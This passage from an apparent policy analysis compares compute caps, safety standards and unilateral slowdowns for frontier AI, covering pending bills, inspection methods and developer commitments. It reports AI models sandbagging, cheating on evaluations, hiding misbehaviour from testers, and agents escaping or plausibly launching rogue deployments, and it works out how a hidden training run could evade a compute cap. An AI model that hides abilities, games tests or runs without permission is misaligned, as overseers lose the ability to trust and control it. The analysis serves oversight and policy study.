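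A bound on inputs could be a compute cap or a limit on the research share, such as the 15 percent that Larsen and Dean propose. A bound on capabilities would need an agreed scale for measuring them. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another. If each may improve on its last model by only a fixed amount a year, both slow down, but the leader stays ahead for as long as the rule lasts. The second company has a strong reason to cheat or to lobby against the rule. If all companies face one ceiling that rises over time, the second can catch up, and neither gains by reaching the ceiling early.

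Under the quoted wording, companies would also specify the bounds themselves. If CAISI couldn't reject loose bounds, the rule would be as weak as California's requirement that companies follow frameworks they write themselves.

CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this power would let it ban fully automated AI research. Oversight requirements can slow development even without a cap on chips. If a person had to approve every experiment and a company's reviewers could handle 200 a day, the company could run no more than 200 a day, even if its AI agents proposed 10,000.

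#### The 18-month wait

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost as soon as the act became law, but most other provisions would take effect 18 months after enactment. If the act became law in June 2027, those provisions would start in December 2028. Gan's full-speed takeoff also lasts 18 months, so a takeoff that began on the day of signing could be over before CAISI set its first bound. Larsen and Dean wanted their cap to start in January 2027.

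Emergency halts would not fill the gap, because the sponsors intend them for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", as Jacobs put it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The monthly danger in Gan's model stays low for most of the first year, so an official might see no emergency even after the race had begun.

Rules for testing and auditing take time to write, so some delay is reasonable. But a temporary cap on the research share needs less preparation, and Congress could include one in the act to apply until those rules are ready.

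Even after 18 months, CAISI would have to choose to use its power. It is part of the Commerce Department, and Bullock wrote in July that the department's secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns.

### Bans on self-improving AI and superintelligence

Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls, according to Stan in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (2026). The ban would last until federal guardrails exist and a new agency approves the activity, so it would never end if the agency never approved anything. Under the SAFE AI Act, by contrast, companies could go as fast as they liked if CAISI did not act.

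The agency would also license training and deployment, so it could block a model before it was trained. Independent auditors would work inside each company and report to the agency, and employees who disabled safeguards could face criminal penalties. Khanna consulted safety nonprofits, including METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers wrote the draft treaty that would halt frontier training. When CNBC reported the plan on September 28, Khanna had shared only a summary.

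The law's effect would depend on how it defines self-improvement. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. If that counts, the law would halt much of the work at leading companies on the day it came into force. If only research with no human involvement counts, a company could keep a few people in the process and continue at nearly the same speed. To prevent that, the definition would need something like SAFE's required levels of oversight.

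On September 23, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The bill has the strictest aim of the pending measures, but the ban would not limit how fast companies approach superintelligence. They could develop AI at any pace until regulators decided that the next model would be superintelligent, and by then most of the takeoff period would be over. The department would need earlier limits to make the ban work.

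### Data-center moratoria

Legislators in New York and several other states have considered moratoriums on new data centers, largely because of concerns about electricity, water and land. AI companies need data centers, so a moratorium could slow AI development even if nobody proposed it for that purpose.

By Gan's formulas, a moratorium covering the whole industry could lengthen takeoff from 18 months to about 22 if the stock of chips then doubled every year instead of every six months. If the stock stopped growing, takeoff could last about 32 months. Unlike a pause on research, a moratorium creates little overhang, provided companies don't stockpile chips during it.

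In practice the effect would be smaller. A state can stop construction only within its borders, and companies can train models in one state for customers in another. They can also fit better chips into existing buildings.

A moratorium also doesn't determine how companies use the chips they already have. With no new chips, a developer that moved its customers' share of compute into research would finish takeoff in about 23 months instead of 32. The public would then lose most of its AI services for a gain of only five months. Adding a minimum share of compute for customers to the moratorium would prevent this.

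A fixed-term moratorium ends on a set date, whatever researchers have learned about controlling AI by then. A moratorium that ends when a state has solved its electricity problem has the same flaw, because its end doesn't depend on that research either.

### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. These controls limit the pace of Chinese developers but not American ones. They take effect before a model's release, because a company without enough chips can't train it. The US government alone decides when to lift them, so a Chinese company can't get them lifted by being careful.

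Gan's formulas imply that a developer with a quarter of the chips would advance half as fast. Smuggling weakens the effect. In December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that Huang denied knowing about the diversion.

Export controls do little to slow AI development inside the United States, where companies would still compete with each other. Khanna's plan would restrict both countries by combining a domestic ban with export controls and agreements with China.

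Export controls could still make a domestic limit safer to adopt. In Gan's model, a common research share reduces the danger much less when it may delay arrival by only a year. If export controls slowed rivals enough to give American companies another year or two of lead, a domestic rule could reserve that time for safety research, whereas without a rule the companies have no reason to wait.

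## Is a compute cap easier to verify than a safety standard?

Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could both limit computing power and enforce safety standards. Inspectors can check a limit on computing power mostly by counting chips and reading records, but to check a safety standard they have to judge whether a company's tests and arguments are good enough. Counting is easier, at least in data centers that a company has declared, but it becomes much harder if someone hides the chips. Even an accurate count becomes a weaker measure of danger each year, because developers keep getting more capable models out of the same amount of computing.

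### What inspectors would count

To verify a compute cap, inspectors need to know how many chips exist, where they are and what they are being used for. New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, as Koopmanschap and Barten explain in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). Inspectors at a handful of factories could record each new chip and follow it to a data center. For older chips, they would check owners' declarations against sales records, building permits and electricity use.

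Finding out what the chips are doing takes several kinds of evidence. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, sorts the methods into human audits, software records, hardware checks and protection for whistleblowers. For a compute cap, they could include:

- **Logs and reruns.** The company declares each job its chips ran. Inspectors repeat a random part of the work and check that they get the same result.
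- **Power readings.** Sensors outside the chips measure how much electricity they draw, which gives a rough check on the total amount of computing.
- **Network taps.** Devices that both sides have examined record a sample of the data passing between servers, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than serving customers does, so heavy traffic is a warning sign.
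- **Attestation.** Secure hardware signs a record of the program a chip ran. The AI Futures Project thinks an AI company could hardly fake such records without physically tampering with its own data centers. A government might do that, so a treaty would need sturdier devices.
- **Staff interviews.** The group thinks that interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough for a US law if the penalties were harsh.

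Network taps are still at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway device that would capture the traffic entering and leaving a cluster for later checking. This traffic would be raw evidence of what the chips did, but someone would still have to check that it matches the company's declaration and that the declared work was legal.

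A cap on the research share also requires some judgment, because auditors have to spot customers that are secretly doing the developer's own research. If a start-up founded by former employees rents a tenth of the chips to generate practice problems for AI models, it appears in the logs only as a paying customer. The AI Futures Project therefore wants auditors to have the same access as privileged employees.

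### Inspections under the draft treaty

The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes much further than a domestic audit. Each government would have 120 days to find every cluster in its territory with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and bring it into a declared facility. The government would also give the treaty's technical body a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and the body's approval. Broken chips would count as working until the body certified their destruction.

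The draft allows medium-sized training runs with approval. Developers would hand over their training code, their data and an estimate of the computing involved. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only permitted methods, but could not take data or storage devices away. The body could demand copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

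Under the draft, monitoring would continue while the chips ran and could include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, readings of power, heat and network traffic, and reruns of declared work. The body could also slow the connections between chips so that they could serve customers but not train a large model. If these methods left too much doubt, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. This resembles a safety-case rule, because the operator loses the use of the chips unless inspectors are satisfied.

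Nuclear inspectors already work in a similar way. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, and has put more than 23,000 seals on equipment and material.

The treaty's research ban is harder to monitor because power meters can't detect an idea for a better training method. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research.

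The draft relies on people on site because today's chips aren't secure enough for remote monitoring. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop. They think engineers could then add the protection to existing chips in one or two years, if inspectors already know where the chips are.

### Hiding a training run

How hard a secret run is to hide depends on the size of the cap. The length of a run is

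time = operations ÷ (number of chips × speed × utilization).

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 8-bit number format that Scher and colleagues assume for training. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so the group assumes they reach half that speed. At that rate, one hundred chips perform 10¹⁷ operations a second and reach the draft's cap of 10²⁴ operations in 10⁷ seconds, or 116 days. The table repeats the calculation for larger clusters and for the higher caps in other proposals.

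| H100 chips | Power needed | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 116 days | 3 years | 317 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 12 days | 116 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 3 hours | 28 hours | 116 days |

A cheater could break the draft's cap in four months with only 100 chips, which cost about $3 million in 2025 and would fit in a 12-meter shipping container. Their cooling units would look like those on 43 percent of American commercial buildings, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity as the chips would. The cheater would still have to keep the chips off the register, find engineers willing to break the law and keep them quiet. If governments track every sale, getting the chips is probably the hardest part.

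Breaking a cap of 10²⁷ in the same time would take 100,000 chips, which would cost about $3 billion and need as much power as a large factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think a cluster of that size would be difficult to hide, though they don't rule out that a determined government could do it.

Satellite images reveal large data centers mainly through their cooling equipment. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images and missed all four smaller ones. By that result, the smallest cluster that satellites reliably reveal has about 10,000 H100s. This estimate comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones.

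Records of who owns the chips can fill part of the gap. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but not roughly a million of them. Many of those probably belong to ordinary businesses, but about 100 chips would be enough to break the draft's cap within four months.

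The draft's cap is so low that inspectors would have to look for very small clusters. Scher and colleagues expect sites with 10,000 chips to be relatively easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They therefore rely on sales records, police powers and whistleblowers for small sites.

### How a cap wears out

As training methods improve, a cheater needs a smaller cluster. Suppose 10²⁷ operations are just enough to train a dangerous model today, and the computing needed falls to a third each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use. A 116-day run that takes 100,000 chips now would take about 33,000 after one year, 11,000 after two and 3,700 after three. Legislators could lower the cap each year to match, but after two years the illegal clusters would be about the smallest that satellites can reliably find. At the fastest rate cited in *The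 Closing Window*, a sixtyfold drop each year, the clusters would shrink to that size in about seven months.

Koopmanschap and Barten call the size at which a policy stops working its *enforcement breaking point*. They expect the search for hidden data centers to reach this point first. Tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones should remain effective longer, because inspectors follow each chip no matter how little computing a dangerous model requires. More efficient chips also make hidden data centers harder to find, since they need less electricity and cooling for the same work.

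A cap on training compute also doesn't limit the computing power used after training. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, use extra computing power each time someone uses them. Several measures of AI progress sped up around the time these models appeared in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. A developer that has reached its training cap can still let its model reason longer or run thousands of copies on the same problem.

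A 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that legal thresholds based on a model's compute may quickly go out of date, because what a system can do also depends on the software around the model and the computing used to run it. The paper suggests regulating the large companies that build the most powerful models, whatever the size of each training run. A cap on the research share takes a similar approach, because it counts all the computing a company uses for research.

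A developer could also get around the cap by training ten specialized models, each just below the limit, and inspectors would have to decide which runs to count together. The draft treaty counts fine-tuning and large searches for better settings as training, but adding them up would still take judgment.

A cheater could also spread one run over many small sites. A single cluster of 1,000 chips could break the draft's cap in 12 days, and 63 exempt clusters of 16 chips have about as much computing power. Slow connections between the sites would make the run take much longer. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that progress in distributed training could make small clusters useful for large runs, which would undermine the case for exempting them.

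### What inspectors would judge

Under a safety standard, an inspector reads the company's safety policy, test results and incident records. A stricter law would also let the inspector question staff, test unreleased models and look inside the company's systems. If the law requires a safety case, the inspector has to decide whether its argument holds.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows what such an argument looks like. Its section on misaligned models makes eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known misbehavior is low. It lists as limitations that the models may have stronger hidden abilities, or recognize tests more often, than the company believes. An inspector would have to judge each claim and then whether the claims together support the conclusion.

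Test results are hard to interpret because a model can fail a test without lacking the ability. The testers may have asked in the wrong way, or the model may have held back on purpose. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning and asked OpenAI to answer a checklist about possible sources of misleading results. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also revealed many cases of cheating. An inspector who could only send questions to the finished model would have had neither the written reasoning nor OpenAI's answers.

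A clean record can also mislead. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* recommends that outsiders examine whether a company's training might suppress evidence of worse misalignment. If a company trains its model until it stops misbehaving in tests, the model may have improved, or it may have learned not to misbehave where testers can see. To tell which, an inspector needs to know how the company trained it.

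Safety work and capability work also overlap. A tool that shows why a model gives up on long tasks might help engineers catch a model that is hiding its abilities, and it might also help them improve the model. If the law sets a minimum for safety research, the company will want to count the tool toward it, and an auditor will have trouble proving that it shouldn't count.

Vague wording leads to further disputes, because a company and its regulator can agree on every fact about a security system and still disagree about whether it is "adequate". Even a threshold that a company writes for itself can be unclear. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold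 for automated research. If a law had required a halt at that threshold, the regulator would have had to decide whether "plausible" was enough to order one.

### What METR's 2026 assessments could establish

From mid-February to mid-March 2026, METR carried out its first assessment across several companies, looking at *rogue deployments*, in which AI agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust, a finding that counting chips could not have produced.

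The companies took part voluntarily, and METR describes the compromises this required. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information. Companies could also remove private details, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It stands by its conclusions, but a regulator deciding which company was breaking the law would need those comparisons.

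METR also reviewed another part of Anthropic's August report, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. A review of documents can show whether an argument makes sense, but not whether the company ran the tests as described.

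In the autumn METR got much deeper access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Across that range, a year of progress at the old rate would take between four and about nine months.

Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers advance faster. Even with access to the evidence, METR did not settle the matter, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to weigh it.

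A law could require companies to admit auditors and forbid companies to withdraw quietly or veto a report. Regular reports on unreleased AI systems could also help rivals hold back, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but a law can't make ambiguous evidence clear.

### Why research skills are getting harder to measure

A conditional halt might apply once a model can do an AI researcher's job, so someone has to measure that ability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is becoming harder. METR uses a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do it. On METR's newer tasks, the best public models reach up to 27 hours, and the figure is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, it will be about 270 hours in a year, or nearly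 seven working weeks. To measure a task that long directly, evaluators would have to pay skilled people to spend weeks on it.

A computer can check whether a program runs or a proof is correct, but people have to judge whether a research idea is worth pursuing. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review. A regulator who looked only at automatically scored tasks could conclude that a model was ready to replace researchers when it still lacked judgment. But waiting for proof of good judgment might mean acting too late, because a model could speed up research a great deal without it.

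Some limits on pace are also hard to verify. To enforce the SAFE AI Act's bounds on capability growth, officials would have to measure capabilities, which METR finds difficult. They could enforce its bounds on inputs by counting chips.

### Mistakes, secrets and bribes

Both kinds of rule will produce false alarms, but those from a compute cap are easier to clear up. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide that use more than 0.1 megawatts. If a search for hidden clusters wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, inspectors would have to visit 100 to 300 sites. A visit would usually settle whether a site had a hidden cluster. A company that wrongly fails a safety assessment can't clear its name as simply, because inspectors can't tell that a model is harmless by visiting a site.

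Missed violations are more worrying than false alarms. Inspectors enforcing a compute cap can miss a hidden cluster, and the cap doesn't stop a company from legally training a dangerous model with better methods. Under a safety standard, inspectors can miss a model that hides its abilities or a company that hides its incidents. They are more likely to catch a large declared developer exceeding its cap than making a weak safety case. Neither rule helps with a small secret project until someone finds it.

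Checking either rule exposes secrets, though different ones. Network taps could reveal customers' data, and the draft treaty would show a company's training code and data to foreign inspectors. Its drafters would let sensitive sites, such as military data centers, use more automated monitoring and admit fewer foreigners, but they recognize that unequal treatment could look unfair. A domestic cap on the share of compute used for research could be less intrusive, since auditors mainly need to know how a company uses its chips. To judge a safety case, they may need to know how the company trains its models, information that Anthropic removed from METR's report. The AI Futures Project suggests using AI systems as auditors, because people can shut them down and erase their memories after the inspection.

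Bias is easier to hide in a risk estimate than in a compute count, and the AI Futures Project thinks the same is true of bribery. If a company bribes an auditor to report that it used 5 percent of its chips for research when it used 20 percent, power readings, job logs and employees can provide evidence that the report is false, and a second auditor can repeat the count. If the company bribes a risk assessor to estimate a 0.5 percent monthly risk of catastrophe instead of 2 percent, other assessors may disagree, but the first can call it an honest difference of opinion.

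A compute cap's advantage in verification depends on records that a bribed auditor doesn't control. The advantage also shrinks when the auditor has to decide what a job was for, because a dishonest auditor can call a research project safety work and defend that as an opinion too.

The AI Futures Project's publication rule for safety research would remove most of that discretion, because auditors would only need to compare the list of jobs with the list of publications. Rivals would also read the publications and have good reason to complain if something were missing. Auditors would still have some discretion over redactions. The group also considers keeping the research secret and having auditors confirm that it is safety work and estimate how much it would improve the company's models. That would protect more secrets, but auditors would again have to tell safety research from capability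 research.

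## Can one firm or one country adopt either kind of rule alone?

Inspections matter most for rules that are worth keeping only if rivals keep them too. Limits on pace depend on this condition, called *reciprocity*, more than safety floors do. A company that guards its models well loses fewer to theft whatever its rivals do, but one that slows down may only let its rivals overtake it.

### What a floor is worth without imitators

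If one country requires its developers to test their models, protect them against theft and withdraw any that misbehave, it has fewer accidents even if no other country copies the law. It may also keep its technological lead for longer, because its models are harder to steal. The AI Futures Project warns that American companies are far from able to keep foreign governments out of their systems, so China could get superhuman AI right after an American company builds it. Customers may also trust safer products more, though trust doesn't always bring sales, as Ford found with seat belts.

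A large market lets a government apply its safety floor to foreign companies. A developer in California or Beijing has to meet the European Union's rules to sell its most capable models in any of the 27 member countries. The EU has much less influence over how fast that developer builds its next model.

A single company gains less by acting alone, because its own safety floor doesn't bind its competitors. In the earlier example with a $100 billion prize, a company that tested fully while its rival skimped expected $5 billion, compared with $20 billion if it skimped too. Cheap precautions can still be worth taking, and so can those that mainly protect the company itself.

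Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar distinction in September 2026, when they were willing to accept more oversight alone but wanted the industry to slow down together. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for an immediate slowdown in AI development. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to take one major safety measure without waiting for anyone else, giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same.

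### When one developer slows down

Gan calculates what happens if one of three racing developers slows down and the other two respond as best they can. If none of them slows down, all three put 50 percent of their compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent.

| Research share of the developer that slows | Research share its rivals choose | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three used the slower share | Part of the common rule's gain achieved |
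|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

Even a developer that nearly stops achieves only about a quarter of the gain a common rule would bring, mostly through its own models. By Gan's formulas, the chance of catastrophe would be 61 percent if the rivals kept racing at 50 percent, so their partial slowdown lowers it by only four more points. They slow down because each now has one serious competitor instead of two and an almost even chance of winning the prize, so it gains less by hurrying.

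The developer that slows alone finishes takeoff about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1 percent. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even after counting the lower risk of a catastrophe that would destroy its business, while each rival's more than doubles. If all three had adopted the slower share, each developer's expected payoff would be more than three times what it is in the race.

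A smaller cut might not slow the rivals at all. In the model, they respond to a slight slowdown by slowing too if the prize is large compared with the business each company keeps whether it wins or loses, and by speeding up if it is small. With three developers, the threshold is a prize worth three times that business. Gan assumes exactly that value, so the rivals barely respond to a slight slowdown.

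In Gan's model, developers can't react to each other's moves, which leaves out one way restraint might spread. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader may slow down first if it expects its rival to hold back afterward.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a commitment alone in September 2023 with its responsible scaling policy. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* said the company was "unilaterally adopting" the policy, and that perhaps the most notable part was the promise to pause training or delay a release if safety measures fell behind. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

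Anthropic hoped that other companies would adopt similar policies and that governments would step in before the safeguards became too demanding for one company. On February 24, 2026, it dropped the unilateral promise. Anthropic (2026) judged that part of the plan had worked. By its account, the policy had pushed the company to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company had put its third safety level into effect in May 2025 at reasonable cost, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original announcement.

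Other parts had failed:

- **Unclear thresholds.** The company's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. An extensive laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic could take precautions of its own on this evidence, but it was too weak to persuade the rest of the industry.
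- **Slow governments.** Washington had turned toward competitiveness and economic growth, and federal discussion of safety had made little progress.
- **Costs beyond one company's reach.** RAND described its highest level of protection against theft as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic considered defining its higher safety levels so that it could easily meet them, but rejected this as contrary to the purpose of its safety policy. It now separates what it will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The current edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on advanced models.

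In the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both limited to models that can roughly automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until it has contained the risk as well as they have.

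Neither promise covers a close race in which some companies are careless. Since April 2026 the policy has stated that Anthropic may consider pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision to the company. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

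The blogger Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider every developer's safety promises worthless.

Anthropic's experience supports the view that a company will adopt safeguards alone if the burden is manageable, but won't promise to stop alone. It is weaker evidence that stopping alone would fail, because a company in a race has a commercial reason to reach that conclusion. Anthropic also acknowledges in its policy that the situation it fears, in which careful developers pause while reckless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". Companies sometimes slow down alone in response to a particular danger, as OpenAI did after its agents escaped in July. In August it announced that it would also slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns.

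### The antitrust obstacle

If slowing alone achieves little, developers could agree to slow together, but competition law is an obstacle. In the September essay, Amodei asked the US government to mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them by issuing a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

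Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued, accusing the companies of agreeing to develop AI more slowly than competition would have required (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say the slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is the public statements of September 12, but they say the coordination began in July, when senior employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

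The plaintiffs object that the companies took a "shortcut" by agreeing among themselves. They don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. If a court accepts this argument, each company could legally slow down on its own, but the companies couldn't privately agree on a common pace. In Gan's model, slowing down alone achieves little.

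An agreement to slow down could hurt customers. Gan's common rule moves chips from research to customers, who would get more service from existing models but wait longer for better ones. Gan's model doesn't include prices or demand, so it can't show whether customers would lose overall. An agreement could also protect the companies already in the lead. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing for concentrating technological and economic power in Anthropic.

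US law leaves some room for cooperation. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that courts judge qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting by a *rule of reason*, which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. Gan thinks regulators could treat rules on research pace and safety differently from agreements on prices, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. Even the White House Accord raises the antitrust problem, because its signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards.

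A waiver looks unlikely. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would grant one, and President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. A law that set the pace directly would not need a waiver, because companies would be obeying Congress rather than making a deal with each other.

### Slowing American companies alone

A US law could bind every American developer, but not their Chinese competitors. Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if companies in democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to convince them to stop. Axios reports that American developers and policymakers also worry about giving up their lead to China, whose openly available models are catching up.

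The AI Futures Project still favors domestic limits. It estimates that American companies lead China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if those companies stopped. Chinese companies learn much of what they know by training on the answers of American models, a method called *distillation*, or by using methods that Americans discovered. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to copy and slow down too.

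The group expects other benefits:

- China might adopt similar rules because it also wants AI development to be safe.
- If it doesn't, the United States can speed up again before it loses the lead.
- Regulators would gain experience that they could use if an international agreement became possible.
- Companies could use the time to improve security, which might even leave the United States further ahead when AI becomes superhuman.

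These are forecasts by people who support slowing down, and no country has tested them. China's pace may depend less on copying as its companies improve. Even the group thinks domestic limits can gain at most a year or so. In Gan's calculations, that year is worth far more if companies put safety research first than if they keep the same split of compute throughout.

### Does deregulation win the race?

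Some American officials want to remove rules so that companies can move faster in response to Chinese competition. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) calls this approach the "Regulation Sacrifice", identifies three assumptions behind it, and argues that it fails even by its own standard, national security.

One assumption is that extra speed produces a lasting lead. On a popular ranking based on users' comparisons of chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the narrowing to cheaper training, open models, leaks, and researchers who take their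 knowledge to new employers.

Safety rules may also slow companies down less than assumed. Abiri cites a review of environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness, and argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty for investors. Chinese companies also work under rules. In 2023 Beijing dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI but kept security assessments and the duty to register algorithms.

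The last assumption is that arriving first makes a country safer. Abiri replies that a country that races without safeguards is more exposed to cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems that nobody can control. Its rivals may soon have the same dangerous capabilities, because the technology spreads quickly.

Abiri's argument supports safety floors better than it supports unilateral limits on pace. If a lead disappears within months, giving up safety to extend it makes little sense, but a country that slows down could lose its lead just as quickly. The chatbot scores are nearly two years old, and they don't measure how much a short lead matters when progress is very fast. On Gan's full-speed path, when the leader finishes takeoff, a rival six months behind has covered only about 29 percent of the distance. That gap might decide a war, or it might close within months if the rival can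 copy or steal the leader's work.

The comparison with environmental rules is limited too, because carmakers and power companies weren't competing for one enormous prize.

### Costly floors need reciprocity too

The more a safety floor slows the companies it covers, the more it depends on other countries or firms adopting similar rules. Disclosure duties barely slow companies, so they need little reciprocity. A standard that no company can meet has the same effect as a pause and needs as much reciprocity as one.

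Many floors lie between these two. If American developers moved a quarter of their research compute into safety work, Gan's square-root rule implies that they would advance about 13 percent more slowly. They have ten times as much computing power as China, so they could probably slow down that much and stay ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses that advantage to argue that the United States would keep its lead under safety rules.

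The loss looks larger when measured in months. A 25 percent safety share can add three months to Gan's takeoff period, which is more than a third of an eight-month lead and three quarters of a four-month lead. Slower copying by Chinese companies would reduce the loss, but supporters of a safety floor would have good reason to want China to adopt one too.

Security rules are a partial exception. They use up some of the adopter's lead but also protect it from theft, so they can be worth adopting alone even when they are expensive. By contrast, a rule on testing for dangerous biological knowledge protects a country only from models that country controls, so the rule is less valuable if anyone can download an equally capable foreign model with no safeguards.

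A rule therefore depends on what rivals do largely because of the delay it causes. A government can adopt a safety floor alone as long as the protection it gains at home is worth the lead it loses.

### A limit that lapses if rivals don't match it

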